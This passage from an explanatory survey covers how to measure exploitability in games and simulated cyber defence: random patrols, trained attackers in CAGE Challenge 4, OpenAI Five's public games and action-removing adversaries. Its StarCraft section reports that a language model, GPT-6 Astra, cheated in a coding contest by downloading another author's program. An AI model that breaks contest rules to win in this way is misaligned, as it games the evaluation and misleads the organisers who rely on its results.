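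Users can weaken a random schedule by trying to make it look more random. During a 60-day test, Coast Guard staff asked whether PROTECT was faulty because it had never started a patrol at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. If each day's patrol is equally likely to start at any of the 24 hours, the chance that a particular hour never comes up in 60 days is (23/24)^60, or about 8%, so on average about two hours will be missing. Forcing patrols into the missing hours would have made the schedule more predictable.

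### Attacking simulated network defences

Organisations already use fixed rules to isolate infected computers automatically, and researchers are training programs to make these decisions instead. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, 2026) know of no such program trained by reinforcement learning that is in production use. The evidence about how attackers would exploit these programs therefore comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks.

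Researchers usually can't compute exact best responses, even in the simulators. In *CyGym* (2025), a player can act on any subset of the devices at each step, so there are too many actions to try them all. Its attack method uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, then searches for better combinations. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) also trains approximate best responses, because an exact one would require solving an intractable decision problem.

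Many defence programs compete on CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated company network where a team of defenders loses points when an attacker disrupts its users or services. The standard attacker follows a fixed script. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small language model to attack four fixed defenders. The model reads a summary of earlier attacks and proposes a complete plan, which a second language model turns into a program. The first model's training reward comes from running that program against the defender. Neither model can look up hidden information, such as which machines are decoys.

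On average, the defenders scored 628% worse against the trained attacker than against the standard one, so a defender that normally scores −100 would score about −728. In CyberWheel, another simulator, the attack eliminated more than 99% of the defender's reward. The trained attacker had learned to avoid decoys and to choose targets based on how far it had already got into them.

Rice and colleagues achieved a similar effect without any training. Their attacker, Wrecker, has the same actions as the standard scripted attacker, but they set its probabilities by hand so that it takes control of machines faster and then spends most of its time doing damage. Two leading defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, each lost about six times as much against it. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116, and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136 to −843. The standard score had understated the worst case because the standard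 attacker wasn't designed to do as much damage as possible.

Apart from sampling error, the scores give lower bounds on each defender's worst-case loss in the simulator. These increases in loss don't measure exploitability, because a perfect defender would probably also lose more to a better attacker, and nobody knows the value of the game.

Rice and colleagues also found that the scores don't always reflect what happens on the simulated network. If a defender orders an action while one of its agents is still busy, the simulator ignores the order without reporting an error. It still deducts a point if the order was a "Restore", which resets a machine, and the published reward tables don't list this penalty. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's usual check for busy agents, its score fell by 146 points per run even though the agents carried out exactly the same actions. The Restore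 penalty also accounts for 40.3 points of the 50.9-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL in the standard test. An organisation with different costs might rank the two defenders differently.

Random variation makes small differences between defenders' scores unreliable. Two copies of the same policy can score as much as 14.9 points apart over 100 runs, because the standard test doesn't fix the policy's random choices. Only 4.65 points separated first and second place on the challenge's leaderboard.

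An attacker on a live network would also have more actions to choose from. The standard attacker has nine, including scanning for services, exploiting one and degrading it, but it cannot steal a password or attack the defence program itself. Lanier and colleagues note that faster simulators usually leave out details of machines, processes and network traffic. The modelled loss can be too low if the simulator omits an attack, or too high if it omits an obstacle to the attacker.

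The defender may also work less well outside the environment it was trained in. *COHORT* (2026) describes learned defence policies as hard to transfer between environments, and Rice and colleagues point out that most alerts in real security centres are noise.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tests defenders against an automated attacker called Lore on a cyber range, a network built for security exercises. It runs the tests with and without simulated users and compares the defenders under different weightings of attack damage and defence costs. A cyber range is closer to a live network than a simulator is, but the researchers still choose the attacker and script the users.

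### OpenAI Five's public games

Opening a program to the public lets many people look for weaknesses at once. In April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five, its program for the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. By OpenAI's count, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and won 42 of them, or 0.6%. Twenty-nine teams won at least once, and a few found ways to win repeatedly.

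The average win rate is a poor measure of the program's exploitability, because most teams played only a few games and had little chance to find a weakness. The results of the most successful teams are better evidence, because repeated wins are unlikely to be luck. If every team played twice and had a 0.6% chance of winning each game, the expected number of teams winning both would be about 0.1. As with a trained adversary, measuring a successful team's true win rate would require new games.

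The public games used a restricted version of Dota 2 with only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, so strategies that needed any of the others could not appear in the results, however many teams took part.

### Players that change the available moves

StarSkirmish is a contest in which language models write programs to play the strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War*. Each model has an hour to write its program, which then plays against other models' programs and some written by people. On 2 October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was losing to strong opponents when it replaced its own program with Stardust, a leading program by Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen. The organiser, Kai McPheeters, wrote that the model "just cheated by downloading a copy of Stardust" (quoted in Frank, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). McPheeters removed the copied code and let the model continue. According to the Chinese news report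 *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (凤凰网, 2026), he said a few hours later that the repaired program could beat top-level entrants.

Stardust follows the rules of StarCraft, so an opponent's exact exploitability would already account for it, but downloading it broke the contest's rules about how to produce a program. An organiser who estimated an opponent's risk only from programs that models wrote in an hour would have missed a much stronger attacker.

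An adversary who controls the software could also change the game. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) studies an adversary that removes some of a player's legal actions before the player chooses, always leaving at least one. The adversary learns which removals do the most damage. The player also keeps learning, but doesn't know that anyone is interfering. The table gives the player's average result per hand in versions of Leduc hold'em with more and more card ranks.

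| Game | Player's information sets | No removal | Random removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 3 ranks | about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| Leduc, 5 ranks | 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| Leduc, 10 ranks | 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| Leduc, 20 ranks | 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

Kujur emphasises that the loss from learned removal rises from 2.2 to 4.8 times the loss from random removal as the game grows. Most of that rise occurs because random removal does less damage in the larger games. In ordinary Leduc, when both methods interfered at the same number of information sets, the player lost 2.32 with learned removal and 1.03 with random removal, so the choice of where to interfere matters.

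In ordinary Leduc, the adversary still reduced the player's result to −1.71 when it could see only the betting and the shared card, not the player's private card. The attack also worked in a pursuit game on a grid, where removing different moves in different positions lowered the player's average score from 0.70 to −0.58. Always removing the "up" move had almost no effect, because the player found other routes.

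These losses don't show that the player's strategy was exploitable in the original game, because removing actions can also lower the best result that any strategy could achieve. In Kuhn poker, for example, an adversary could stop the second player from ever calling a bet. The first player could then win one chip every hand by always betting. No strategy for the second player would reduce that loss, so the second player's exploitability in the altered game would be zero.
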